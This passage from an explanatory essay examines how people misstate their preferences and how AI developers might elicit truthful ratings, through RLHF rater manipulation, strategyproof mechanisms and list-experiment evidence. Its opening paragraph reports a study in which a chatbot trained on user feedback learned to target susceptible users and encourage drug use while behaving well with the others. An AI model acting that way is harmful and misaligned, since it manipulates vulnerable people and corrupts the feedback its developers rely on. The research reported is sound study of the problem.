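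In another scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist and learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it for doing so. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, it learned to recognise and target them while treating the others properly. Williams and colleagues tried using another language model to filter out problematic conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show how often training on real users' ratings would have these effects, but it shows that a chatbot can learn to change the behaviour its developers treat as evidence.

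### Approving a rule and buying the car

Sometimes people endorse one thing but would choose another, without any mistake or pretence. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) surveyed 1,928 Americans in six online studies. In one, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy various cars, from 0 to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them for the greater good and 50 for one that would protect them.

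Nobody in these studies bought a car, so both answers are stated preferences. The first need not be a performance, because the same person could sincerely give both. To see how, suppose everyone owns one car and walks equally often, and in each emergency either the car's one passenger or ten pedestrians will die. Let r be a car owner's yearly chance of being the passenger in such an emergency. The table gives her total yearly risk of dying in one, whether in her car or on foot.

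| Her car | Everyone else's cars spare pedestrians | Everyone else's cars protect passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Spares pedestrians | r | 11r |
| Protects her | 0 | 10r |

A buyer lowers her own risk by r if she chooses the car that protects her, whatever others buy. But if everyone does that, her risk is 10r, ten times what it would be if every car spared pedestrians. Someone who cared only about her own survival could therefore approve of a rule that every car must spare pedestrians, yet refuse to follow it alone.

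A law that bound every self-driving car would remove only part of this conflict. Participants' median stated likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 21 with such a law and 59 without one. This drop still fits the explanation, because people can avoid the rule by not buying the car. It also fits insincerity, since some participants may have endorsed self-sacrifice because it sounded noble, and the survey answers don't show which participants were sincere.

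Developers therefore need to decide which question their system should answer. A landlord may support a citywide rent cap while charging the market rent himself, because lowering his own rent would cost him money without making the city much more affordable. A system trained only on his rents would wrongly classify him as opposed to the cap. A system advising the city should weigh his view of the cap, while one managing his flats should use the rent he wants to charge. This distinction doesn't explain the gap between the candidate's 8 and her 6, because her speech and her votes were about the same law.

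## The case for changing the incentives under which people state preferences

Behaviour and statements share a weakness because both depend on what people stand to gain. A developer could therefore ask people again under conditions where telling the truth serves them best, instead of looking for the more honest of the two.

Suppose a committee of five sets the strictness of a rent cap by averaging its members' numbers. The candidate privately wants 5, and the other four members say 1, 3, 4 and 7. If she says 5, the average is 4. If she says 10, the average is 5, which is what she wants. Now suppose the committee instead uses the median, the middle number when all five are sorted. The median is 4 whether she says 5 or 10, and it falls if she says anything below 4, so she can't do better than say 5.

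The main attraction of changing the incentives is that developers don't have to estimate how much each person exaggerates. A better procedure makes people's statements reliable, so the developer can accept them as given, and the objection that the system attributes to people preferences they never stated no longer applies. People who exaggerate skilfully also lose their advantage over people who don't.

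The median removes only one motive, though. If tenants are watching the committee, she may still say 8 to please them. The decision would not change, since the median would stay at 4, but a model trained on the minutes would learn the 8 recorded there.

### Questions that reward a truthful answer

Governments often use surveys to find out what people would pay for things that no shop sells, such as a cleaner river. Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, analysed how people would answer if they always gave the answer that served them best. They call a question "consequential" if the respondent thinks the answers may influence what an agency does, and cares what it does. If a question isn't consequential, economic theory predicts nothing about the answer, because every answer leaves the respondent equally well off. On this view, strategic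 incentives are useful because answers can't be interpreted without them.

A consequential question can still reward lying. In Carson and Groves's analysis, the truth is the best answer when four conditions hold: the question offers a yes-or-no choice between the present situation and one alternative, a yes makes the alternative more likely, the agency can make people pay if the alternative goes ahead, and the answer has no effect on other decisions.

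To see why, suppose a city asks tenants about a new rent tribunal that would cost each household £50 a year in tax. Let V be what the tribunal is worth to a tenant, c the tax and p the amount by which her yes raises the chance that the city creates it. Her expected gain from saying yes is

$$p(V - c)$$

If the tribunal is worth £20 to her, this is negative, so she says no. If it is worth £80, she says yes. The size of p doesn't matter as long as she thinks it is above zero.

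The result changes if the city plans to pay for the tribunal with donations. A tenant who values it at £20 can then say yes in the survey, refuse to donate and hope that others pay. When the collection starts, even a tenant who values it at £80 may give nothing, hoping that others will. The survey overstates support and the donations understate it, so in this case tenants' behaviour is no better a guide to their preferences than their statements.

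Adding a third option can also lead people to abandon their favourite to stop the option they like least. The votes in Collective Constitutional AI had a similar problem because the statements competed for a limited number of places, so a vote against one could help another.

An audience adds another term to the tenant's calculation. If saying yes earns her approval worth R, her gain is p(V − c) + R. With a tribunal worth £20 and a p of one in a thousand, her stake in the outcome is 3 pence, and any approval worth more than that will make her say yes. A developer who wants private preferences therefore has to keep the answers secret as well as make them affect the outcome.

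In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) extended the theory to sequences of yes-or-no questions and tested it in a field experiment. Some participants made financially binding decisions, while others made decisions with no direct financial consequences. The results suggest that people can answer truthfully if they think their decisions have more than a weak chance of influencing policy. This is encouraging because critics of such surveys usually point to hypothetical bias, the tendency to overstate what one would pay when no payment follows. An AI developer could apply the same conditions by putting one proposed rule change to a secret vote and promising in advance to act on the result.

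### Answers that are more common than people expect

Many questions about values lead to no decision, so nothing depends on the answers. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed paying people for honest answers that nobody can check. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. Someone who gives answer k then receives the score

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} + \alpha \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

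Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is her own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second, with a positive weight α, is highest when her predictions match the actual shares.

Suppose a developer privately asks a large group of candidates whether the rent cap goes too far. They all know that either 40 per cent or 10 per cent of candidates have such doubts, and before considering their own view they think the two equally likely. A doubter's own view is evidence for the higher figure, so by Bayes' rule she raises its probability to 80 per cent and predicts that 34 per cent of candidates will say "too far". A supporter lowers that probability to 40 per cent and predicts 22 per cent. The table shows the first term of the score when everyone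 answers honestly.

| Actual share of doubters | Geometric mean of predictions | Score for "too far" | Score for "not too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 26% | 0.42 | −0.20 |
| 10% | 23% | −0.83 | 0.16 |

A doubter expects a score of about 0.17 if she tells the truth and −0.12 if she lies. A supporter expects 0.02 for the truth and −0.33 for a lie. The doubter does better by telling the truth, even though she expects to be in the minority, because she expects doubt to be more common than the supporters think and the score rewards that difference. A payment for agreeing with the majority would not give her this incentive.

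This reasoning assumes that the other respondents are honest. Suppose instead that 999 of 1,000 candidates repeat the public line, and that everyone predicted 1 per cent would express doubt. The one candidate who honestly expresses doubt scores ln(0.001/0.01), or −2.3. Prelec's method can therefore penalise honest answers when preference falsification is widespread and people expect it to continue. The standard version also requires a large group whose members start from the same beliefs, as the candidates did here.

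Few respondents could check that this formula rewards honesty, so most would have to trust the developer. Researchers have since proposed many other mechanisms of this kind, and Lehmann (2024) reviews them and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply. The payment also has to be worth more to respondents than what they gain by lying. A small prize won't persuade a candidate to admit her doubts if she thinks the answer could leak and lose her the election.

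### How one rater can mislead a model

Raters in RLHF influence the trained model through the responses they mark as better. In the set-up Kleine Buening and colleagues analysed, k raters each compare a fixed set of n pairs of responses. The reward a rater gets from a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy or length. The developer knows the features but not the weights. A truthful rater marks the pairs according to her own weights, with the random error of the Bradley-Terry model. A strategic rater marks them as if she had different weights, which she chooses so that the final model suits her. The developer wants the model that gives raters the highest average reward.

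They examined two methods that estimate each rater's weights separately. The first maximises the raters' total reward, and the second maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. A rater can manipulate both. In their most damaging example, a rater manipulates the first method by overstating the importance of a feature that no rater cares about. Here is a version with numbers filled in.

| | Accuracy | Slant towards her party | Bullet points |
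|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.990 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

Ten raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 0.1. An eleventh cares only about slant, with a weight of 1. If all of them are truthful, A has a total reward of 0.99 and B has 0.10, so the developer trains the model to give A. The method allows no weight above 1, so the eleventh rater can't claim to care more about slant. Instead she marks the pairs as if she cared only about bullet points, with a weight of 1. B's apparent total rises to 0.995, just above A's, and the model learns to give B. Her true reward rises by 0.1, the other ten's rewards fall to zero, and the true total falls from 0.99 to 0.10.

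Her lie works because bullet points and slant happen to be correlated in the available responses. It would also be hard to spot, since a preference for bullet points looks innocent.

### What it costs to rule out manipulation

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method, one that no rater can gain from misleading, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case. Their proof treats responses as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, if a voting rule can produce three or more outcomes and voters may rank them in any order, it can prevent strategic voting only by letting one fixed voter decide.

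Suppose ten raters judge two of many possible responses. The first is worth 1 to rater one and nothing to the other nine. The second is worth 0.99 to rater one and 1 to each of the others. If rater one decides, the first response wins with a total value of 1, although the second has a total of 9.99. Choosing a different rater doesn't help, because a similar case exists for each one. Choosing the rater by lottery leaves the same worst-case limit.

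The theorem leaves a way out, since it applies only when preferences can take any form. Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about what the model can do, and propose a method that has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own comparisons.
2. Work out a range of weights that is likely to contain the true ones.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, allowing for every combination of weights within those ranges.
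4. Train the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The method is called "pessimistic" because of its last step. In the bullet-point example, ten of the eleven raters give bullet points no weight, so the median stays at zero whatever the eleventh rater pretends to prefer.

The added assumption is that the model can adjust each feature separately, within fixed limits. People can then state how much of each feature they want, and taking the median of their answers doesn't reward exaggeration, as in the committee. But real features are often linked. For example, a more cautious answer may be less useful, and a more thorough one is usually longer.

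Even under this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because an estimation error can push a median across zero and let a rater gain by lying. The most she can gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. Her comparisons also have to cover the full range of behaviour that a lie could produce, which is more than developers normally need to find the best model.

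The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If three raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and two give it −1, the median is 0.1 but the average is −0.34, so the method adds a feature that does more harm than good. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best model as raters and comparisons increase, but the result requires the median to approach the average, which won't happen in a population this lopsided.

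The method also doesn't deal with raters who want to look respectable. If most of them choose the warm endorsement of the rent cap because it seems the proper choice, the median shifts toward that endorsement.

### When a rater can lie only about direction

Ordinary RLHF is simpler than the methods in these proofs, because it pools all the comparisons without recording who made them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, proved that this pooling can bring RLHF close to a strategyproof rule, a lottery that picks a rater at random for each question and follows that rater's choice. If preferences are weighted sums of known features, as the earlier proofs also assume, and the training questions match those the model will face in use, the trained model benefits or harms each person by the same amount, on average,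 as the lottery would.

Raters can exploit this lottery only if their marks are noisy. Suppose a rater slightly prefers one type of response and, because of random error, marks it as better 60 per cent of the time. If she marks it every time instead, her mild preference looks like a strong one and the model produces that type more often. But if raters always mark the response they prefer, however slight the preference, she can't exaggerate because she already marks it every time. She could lie only by marking the response she likes less, which would make the model worse for her, so pooled RLHF is strategyproof in this noiseless limit.

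This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs. The method that the eleventh rater manipulated adds up the strength of people's preferences, so one rater's false enthusiasm could outweigh ten honest opinions. The lottery instead fixes each rater's influence on a question in advance.

The drawback is again that strength of feeling doesn't count. If nine people each gain 1 from a response and a tenth person loses 20, the lottery chooses it nine times out of ten, despite a net loss of 11. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that the worst-case shortfall of such lotteries has no limit. They also calculated the shortfall from recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, and found it modest in all four cases, because minorities with strong preferences rarely faced majorities with mild ones. The lottery still left some of the 2,387 people who had judged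 chatbot responses worse off than choosing responses at random would have.

Real marks contain noise, and developers can't be sure that their training questions match what users will ask. The result still suggests that ordinary RLHF is harder to manipulate than the first set of proofs implies, at least when raters have clear preferences.

### Paying for honesty

Payments can remove the incentive to lie while still taking account of how strongly people feel. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers several groups, such as the departments of a company, that share one fine-tuned model and its cost. It shows that if the developer maximises the groups' total reward and charges nothing, a group can nearly always gain by misreporting its preferences, for instance by exaggerating its dislike of its least favourite response.

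Their solution adapts the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a payment rule that charges each group for the loss its report imposes on the others. Suppose one version of the model is worth 6 to the legal department and nothing to two other departments, which value a second version at 3 and 2. The first version wins by 6 to 5, and the legal department pays the 5 that the others lose. If the legal department valued that version at only 4 but claimed 6, it would still pay 5, and so lose 1 by exaggerating. The rule suits companies that buy a service together, but it suits citizens less well because a rich person can afford to report stronger preferences. It would also be odd to charge workers whom the developer is paying to rate responses.

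*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) instead rewards raters with influence. The system gives more weight to raters whose past judgements turned out to be accurate, and the paper proves that this makes honesty the best strategy. It works for questions that sensor data can later answer, such as whether a road was congested, but sensor data can't determine how strict a rent cap should be.

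When nobody can check whether an answer is right, a developer can compare raters' answers with one another. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a scheme based on agreement between raters, which is meant to reward both effort and honesty. They also want to stop raters from earning the reward by all giving the same uninformed answer, but they have yet to prove that the scheme does this.

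Other researchers train neural networks to find good rules. During training, a program searches for lies that would benefit the person telling them and penalises the rule for any it finds. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that a weak search will miss some of these lies, so a rule may appear to discourage lying in training but fail against people who try harder to find a lie that works.

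### Giving manipulable data less weight

A developer who can't make honesty the best policy can still make exaggeration less rewarding. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied how much weight a decision should give to data that people can distort. In their model, η is what a person's data would show if she had no reason to distort it, and γ is how strongly she responds to incentives. She sees the weight β that the developer gives to her data, and produces

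$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

where m measures how easy the data are to manipulate. The developer estimates η as βx plus a constant and wants the smallest expected squared error.

For the candidates, η would be private support for the rent cap and x the stated number. Because γ varies between candidates, the developer can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every stated number.

Take the case where η and γ each have a variance of 1 and no correlation, and m = 1. With the best constant, the averages cancel out and the expected squared error is

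$$(1 - \beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first part is the error from paying too little attention to real differences between candidates. The second comes from exaggeration, and it rises steeply with the weight because a higher weight makes candidates exaggerate more and makes the developer more sensitive to their exaggeration.

| Weight β | How the developer arrives at it | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
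| 0 | Ignores the statements and gives everyone the average | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Chooses the best weight in advance and keeps to it | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Keeps updating the weight until it stops changing | 0.32 |
| 1 | Gives the statements full weight | 1.00 |

Giving people's statements full weight would be ideal if nobody reacted to it. Once people do react, full weight is as bad as ignoring the statements. A developer who notices this might collect new statements and estimate the best weight again. If the weight in use is β, the best weight for the new data is 1/(1 + β²), and the two are equal at about 0.68.

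That weight is self-consistent but slightly too high, and the best choice is 0.59. Lowering the weight a little barely reduces accuracy, because the developer is starting from the best use of the existing data, and it leads people to state their preferences more honestly.

A developer who sets the weight at 0.59 has to resist raising it later. Once candidates have adapted to 0.59, the most accurate weight for their statements is 0.74, and switching to it would reduce the error to 0.26 until candidates noticed. They would then exaggerate more, and repeated updating would bring the weight back to 0.68. Frankel and Kartik therefore argue that the developer should commit in advance to using less of the information than will look best afterwards.

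Competition makes this harder because, as Frankel and Kartik point out, a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage to its rivals. An AI company might face the same pressure. Their conclusion can also reverse if the developer wants to measure the ability to respond to incentives, as when a college values a talent for studying.

### A test with phones in Kenya

In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2018) tested a related idea on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Lenders in Kenya often base loan decisions on how people use their phones, and some borrowers have learned to game the lenders' formulas. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it inferred about them.

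They first measured how easily people could change each habit. In some weeks the app paid participants a fixed amount whatever they did. In others it rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example with 12 shillings for every incoming call. The number of texts people sent was 49 times as responsive to these rewards as the number of people they called during working hours.

The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income. A standard formula used outgoing calls, outgoing texts and incoming texts. A second formula, designed to account for manipulation, kept most of the weight on calls, cut the weight on outgoing texts by nearly three quarters and replaced incoming texts with evening texts. Only some participants saw the exact formula. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in payments, in US dollars.

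| Condition | Standard formula | Formula that anticipates manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for seeming rich | 3.574 | 3.583 |
| Reward, secret formula | 3.549 | 3.525 |
| Reward, published formula | 3.675 | 3.484 |

The second formula did very slightly worse than the standard one on undistorted data and about 5 per cent better when participants knew how the formula worked. Across all the characteristics the app was meant to predict, the second formula's advantage when published was 12 per cent. Publication worsened the standard formula's performance by 17 per cent on average and the second formula's by 6 per cent.

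These are modest gains from noisy data. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, and each of the two published income formulas was tested in fewer than 100 person-weeks. Phone habits also aren't statements of preference, so applying the result to ratings is an extrapolation. But the method would carry over fairly directly. A developer could randomly vary how much influence a rating has, measure how far people's ratings shift, and give less weight to the kinds of ratings that shift most.

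Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the common alternative of retraining a formula whenever people learn to game it. In one artificial example, the retrained formula relied heavily on an easily manipulated behaviour, then on others, then on the first again, and it was still alternating after 1,000 rounds. Each version fitted the latest data well but failed once people responded to it. A formula designed to account for this response had less than 1 per cent of the retrained formula's error, even in the latter's better rounds.

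### Where new incentives don't reach

Most pretraining text already exists, and nobody can ask its authors again under different incentives. A member of parliament who spoke in 1950 can't take part in a secret vote or earn a truth-serum score. Comparing living politicians' public and private answers could help a developer correct old speeches, but changing the incentives was meant to avoid that kind of correction, which also assumes that politicians exaggerated as much in 1950 as they do now.

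Living speakers may not care about the model either. These procedures all work by changing what a person gains from influencing a decision, a payment or a trained system, but the candidate at her rally wants votes. If a developer announces that its model will ignore exaggeration, she loses nothing by continuing to exaggerate, because the tenants in the hall are still listening. The developer would have to ask her in private, and she would have to believe that the tenants would never learn her answer. Even then, better incentives wouldn't correct honest mistakes or self-deception.

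Finally, people adapt to any correction they know about. If a developer gives extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest, a candidate can admit one small doubt to the tenants to make the rest of her speech count for more. Keeping the method secret would delay this. But the median, the truth serum and the payment rules all depend on people knowing that honesty serves them best, and they have little reason to believe that if the developer won't say how it uses their answers.

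## How far public statements differ from private views

Correcting the candidate's 8, or arranging a secret vote to replace it, is worthwhile only if the 8 differs noticeably from her private view. If politicians mostly say what they believe, subtracting 3 points adds more error than it removes. For decades, social scientists have tried to measure the gap between public and private views, mostly by surveying ordinary citizens. Their estimates range from about zero to more than 20 percentage points.

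### Why dissent can stay hidden

Timur Kuran's theory explains how the gap can become large. In his model, a person choosing what to say in public weighs three things. The first is her satisfaction with the outcome itself, such as a change of government. This has little influence in a large society, because her words hardly affect the outcome. The second is her reputation, because each political camp rewards its supporters and punishes its opponents, and a bigger camp can do more of both. The third is the value of expressing herself, because pretending is unpleasant and becomes more so the further it is from her real view.

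A simplified version shows how reputation and self-expression interact. Let e be the discomfort a person feels when she hides her opposition to the government, and let S be the share of people who already oppose it openly. Suppose the punishment for joining them is 10(1 − S), so it shrinks as their number grows. She speaks out when e is at least as large as the punishment, which means when

$$S \geq 1 - \frac{e}{10}$$

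The share on the right is her threshold. If e is 8, she waits until 20 per cent of people openly oppose the government. If e is 9, she needs only 10 per cent. Someone who is content with the government has an e of zero and a threshold of 100 per cent.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), an article about the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran imagines ten people with thresholds of 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person speaks out whatever the others do, which puts open opposition at 10 per cent. The next two won't speak out until it reaches 20 per cent, so they stay quiet, and so does everyone else.

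Suppose one of those two becomes slightly angrier and her threshold falls from 20 to 10. She joins the first dissenter, and opposition reaches 20 per cent. That is enough for the person whose threshold is still 20 to join, which raises opposition to 30 per cent and brings in the next person, and so on until nine of the ten openly oppose the government. Only the person with a threshold of 100 still supports it.

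In the simplified version, nine of the ten people disliked the government all along. Only one person's e changed, from 8 to 9, yet public opposition rose from 10 to 90 per cent. If the person with a threshold of 30 had become angrier instead, and her threshold had fallen to 20, public opposition would have stayed at 10 per cent. The size of a change in public opinion is therefore weak evidence of the size of the change in private opinion. Kuran (1989) used this reasoning to explain why a privately hated regime can look unshakeable and then collapse after a minor shock.

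He also argued that a revolution can reverse the pressure, giving people who were happy under the old regime a reason to claim they had always opposed it. A model trained on speeches from before and after the revolution would need to discount the earlier support for the old regime and the later opposition to it.

### Many statements, little evidence

In Kuran's example, what each person says depends on what the others say, so ten statements provide much less evidence than ten independent ones would. Suppose a declaration of support is twice as likely if the government is truly popular as if it isn't. A learner that treats nine such declarations as independent will multiply the odds that the government is popular by 2⁹, or 512. But if eight of the nine speakers would have followed the ninth whether or not the government was popular, the learner should multiply the odds by only 2.

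A large archive from a single country and period may have the same weakness. A few hundred anonymous answers or private letters, written under different incentives, could then add more information about private views than another million newspaper articles.

People may also sincerely adopt the majority's view. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues (2022) used survey experiments in Russia to test whether people support a leader more because he seems popular. Information that made Vladimir Putin seem less popular reduced respondents' support for him, and further tests suggested that their views had really changed. Public statements can therefore change the private views that a developer is trying to infer from them.

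Kuran's model shows that a large hidden opposition is possible, but not how often one exists. A country where nine in ten people are content produces the same public record as the ten people in his model did before the shock. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to ask people about their views in a way that protects the respondents.

### How a list experiment works

A list experiment hides each person's answer by asking only for a total. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) illustrates the method with a survey about vote buying in Kenya's 2007 election. Interviewers read one randomly chosen group a list of four ordinary campaign experiences, such as seeing posters or meeting a politician, and asked respondents how many they had had, but not which ones. A second group heard the same list plus a fifth item, receiving money from a party or politician.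 For a third group, the fifth item was voting for a party or politician because of such money.

The first group reported 1.73 experiences on average, the second 1.93 and the third 1.96. People were assigned to lists at random, so the extra item on the second and third lists should account for each group's difference from the first. About 20 per cent of people had therefore received money, and about 23 per cent had voted for someone because of it. When interviewers asked directly, a similar share admitted receiving money, but far fewer admitted that it had swayed their vote.

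The second estimate should not be higher than the first, because nobody can be swayed by money they didn't receive. The difference is probably due to random error, the main drawback of list experiments. Only some respondents hear the sensitive item, and answers to the other items add noise. With 2,000 respondents, a direct question typically has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a list experiment. A researcher would need about 28,000 people for a list experiment to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000.

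A precise but biased answer can still be closer to the truth than an unbiased but noisy one. If b is the bias of the direct question, and the two methods have standard errors s_D and s_L, the list has the lower expected squared error when

$$b^2 > s_L^2 - s_D^2$$

| Respondents | Standard error, direct question | Standard error, list experiment | Bias above which the list is better |
|---|---|---|---|
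| 500 | 2.2 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| 2,000 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

All figures are in percentage points. The break-even values for 1,000 and 2,000 respondents match those in the *Errata* to the article, and the other two follow from the same formula. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues collected, 98 were so small that a direct question would probably have given a more accurate estimate.

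The method also assumes that respondents count the sensitive item honestly and that its presence doesn't change how they count the others. It doesn't conceal the answer of anyone to whom all five items apply, because a total of five reveals it. It also can't uncover truths that people hide from themselves. Because the method estimates only a group's average, it can't identify which speakers in a training set were insincere.

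### Is Putin as popular as the polls say?

Surveys about Putin show how much can depend on the second assumption. For *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2017), Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues asked Russians in early 2015 how many politicians on a list they supported. In the January survey, people shown three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same three plus Putin supported 1.92. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81 per cent supported Putin, compared with 86 per cent who said so when asked directly. The team concluded that his popularity was mostly genuine.

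The same researchers repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022 and found much larger gaps (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023, *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*). They also tested politicians whom Russians had no obvious reason to praise insincerely, including the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982, so they did not simply report that a fifth of Russians were lying to pollsters.

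| Survey | Politician | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 79–81% | 5–7 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46–48% | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

Frye and colleagues think the gaps between direct answers and list estimates more likely come from artificial deflation, an error in which people undercount when a list gets longer, than from fear. If fear explained the gaps, Russians in 2021 would have been about as afraid to criticise Brezhnev as to criticise Putin, yet willing to admit support for Alexei Navalny, an opposition leader whom the authorities had just arrested. About 20 per cent said they supported Navalny when asked directly, and the list estimates were between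 15 and 23 per cent. If artificial deflation explains the gaps, Putin may have been roughly as popular as the polls suggested, and Navalny more popular than they suggested.

Subtracting the gap for Castro from the gap for Putin gives a rough estimate of how much pretence remains. In June 2022 the result was 7 points with lists of politicians and −2 points with lists of everyday statements, such as being satisfied with one's income. The lists of everyday statements produced even larger gaps for both men. The margin of error is more than ten points either way, so these figures are compatible with no pretence or a good deal of it.

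The subtraction also assumes that deflation affects every politician equally. Frye and colleagues accept that it may not, in which case these lists can't show how popular any politician is. They still believe that Putin's support rose after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, because the list estimates and the direct answers both increased.

### Trust in the Chinese government

Estimates for China vary more widely. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) describes earlier list experiments on trust in national leaders or the central government. People overstated their trust by an estimated 4 percentage points in a face-to-face survey, compared with 25 and 28 points in two online surveys.

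Their own online survey of 1,602 people in 2018 fell between these results. When asked directly, 90.4 per cent said they trusted the central government, but the list implied 76.7 per cent. For local government the figures were 72.3 and 67 per cent. The largest gap concerned the removal of the presidential term limit a few weeks before the survey began. Among people who took a side when asked directly, 59.6 per cent supported the change, but the list put their support at about 37 per cent.

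Careless answers could explain some of this. If a few respondents pick a total at random, the list estimate moves towards 50 per cent, so it falls further for a government with 90 per cent support than for one with 72 per cent. But random answers can't move an estimate from above 50 per cent to well below it, so they don't explain the result for the term limit. Artificial deflation might explain part of that result, as it did in Russia.

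Even when the average gap is modest, many dissenters may be hiding their views. If the list estimate is right, 23.3 per cent of these respondents didn't trust the central government. The gap of 13.7 points then means that nearly 60 per cent of those who distrusted it said they trusted it, assuming that nobody who trusted it claimed to distrust it. A model trained on the direct answers would get the majority view right, but fewer than half of the dissenters would appear as dissenters in its training data.

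Misreporting can also distort what a learner concludes about the causes of people's views. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) compared two large, nationally representative Chinese surveys of trust in county and district officials. Trust was 37.8 per cent in the 2014 survey, which asked people directly, and 23.4 per cent in the 2015 survey, which used a list. Part of the difference may come from the questions themselves, because the direct question used a scale from 0 to 10 and the researchers counted any answer above 5 as trust.

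The study mainly tested whether health insurance and pensions make people trust officials more. People who had these benefits expressed more trust when asked directly, but in the list data the association was close to zero or slightly negative. A system that used the direct answers to advise a government might recommend welfare spending to win trust in local officials, which the list data don't support.

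Subtracting the same amount from everyone's answers would not fix the error, because the difference between insured and uninsured people would stay the same. The developer would need to know how much each group exaggerates. Nicholson and Huang found that people with high incomes overstated their trust in both levels of government, while people with low incomes didn't. But Li and colleagues reviewed earlier Chinese studies and found conflicting evidence about whether older or better-educated people misreport more.

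### The average gap across topics

Blair and colleagues combined three decades of list experiments to estimate how large these gaps usually are. They subtracted each list estimate from the matching direct answer, so a positive number means people overstate something in public. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| Topic | What researchers expected | Average gap | 95% interval | Experiments |
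|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for authoritarian regimes | Overstated | +14 | 7 to 21 | 21 |
| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | Understated | −8 | −16 to 0 | 13 |
| Vote buying | Understated | −8 | −13 to −4 | 19 |
| Voting in elections | Overstated | +7 | −1 to 14 | 10 |
| Racial prejudice | Understated | +4 | −2 to 9 | 9 |
| Religious prejudice | Understated | −1 | −7 to 4 | 12 |
| Prejudice about sexual orientation | Understated | −1 | −8 to 6 | 16 |

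On average, the lists revealed no hidden prejudice. This surprised the researchers, because Americans who express tolerant views are a standard example of people saying the respectable thing. Respondents may have meant what they said, at least on the specific questions in these surveys, or they may have realized what the list was for and hidden their views there too. The method is too noisy to detect small gaps, and Blair and colleagues claim only that average gaps of 10 or 15 points are unlikely on most topics.

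The 14-point figure for authoritarian regimes may be too high. Four of the 34 experiments on such regimes are the 2015 ones about Putin, where Castro's results later suggested artificial deflation. If respondents in other teams' experiments also undercounted longer lists, some of the apparent fear is a counting error. For topics that people understate, undercounting would instead hide part of a real gap.

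Gaps can be larger where researchers can check answers against records. Blair and colleagues cite an earlier review in which 30 to 70 per cent of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. In the 1952 American election study, 74 per cent of respondents said they had voted, though official turnout was 63 per cent. But some respondents may have misremembered, and voters may be more willing to answer surveys, so the 11-point gap may not come entirely from a wish to look like good citizens.

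Blair and colleagues argue that people alter their answers only if four conditions hold. They must have in mind someone, possibly themselves, who might judge them, think that person could learn their answer, believe that person prefers a particular answer, and expect a bad consequence for giving a different one.

A developer could use the same checklist to decide which training data to worry about. The candidate at her rally meets all four conditions. A paid rater may too, if a supervisor reviews the ratings and the rater could lose work over a wrong one. The writer of an anonymous kettle review probably meets none of them. Nobody in these studies rated chatbot responses, so the size of any gap between raters' public and private views is still unknown.

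### Speaking and staying silent in democracies

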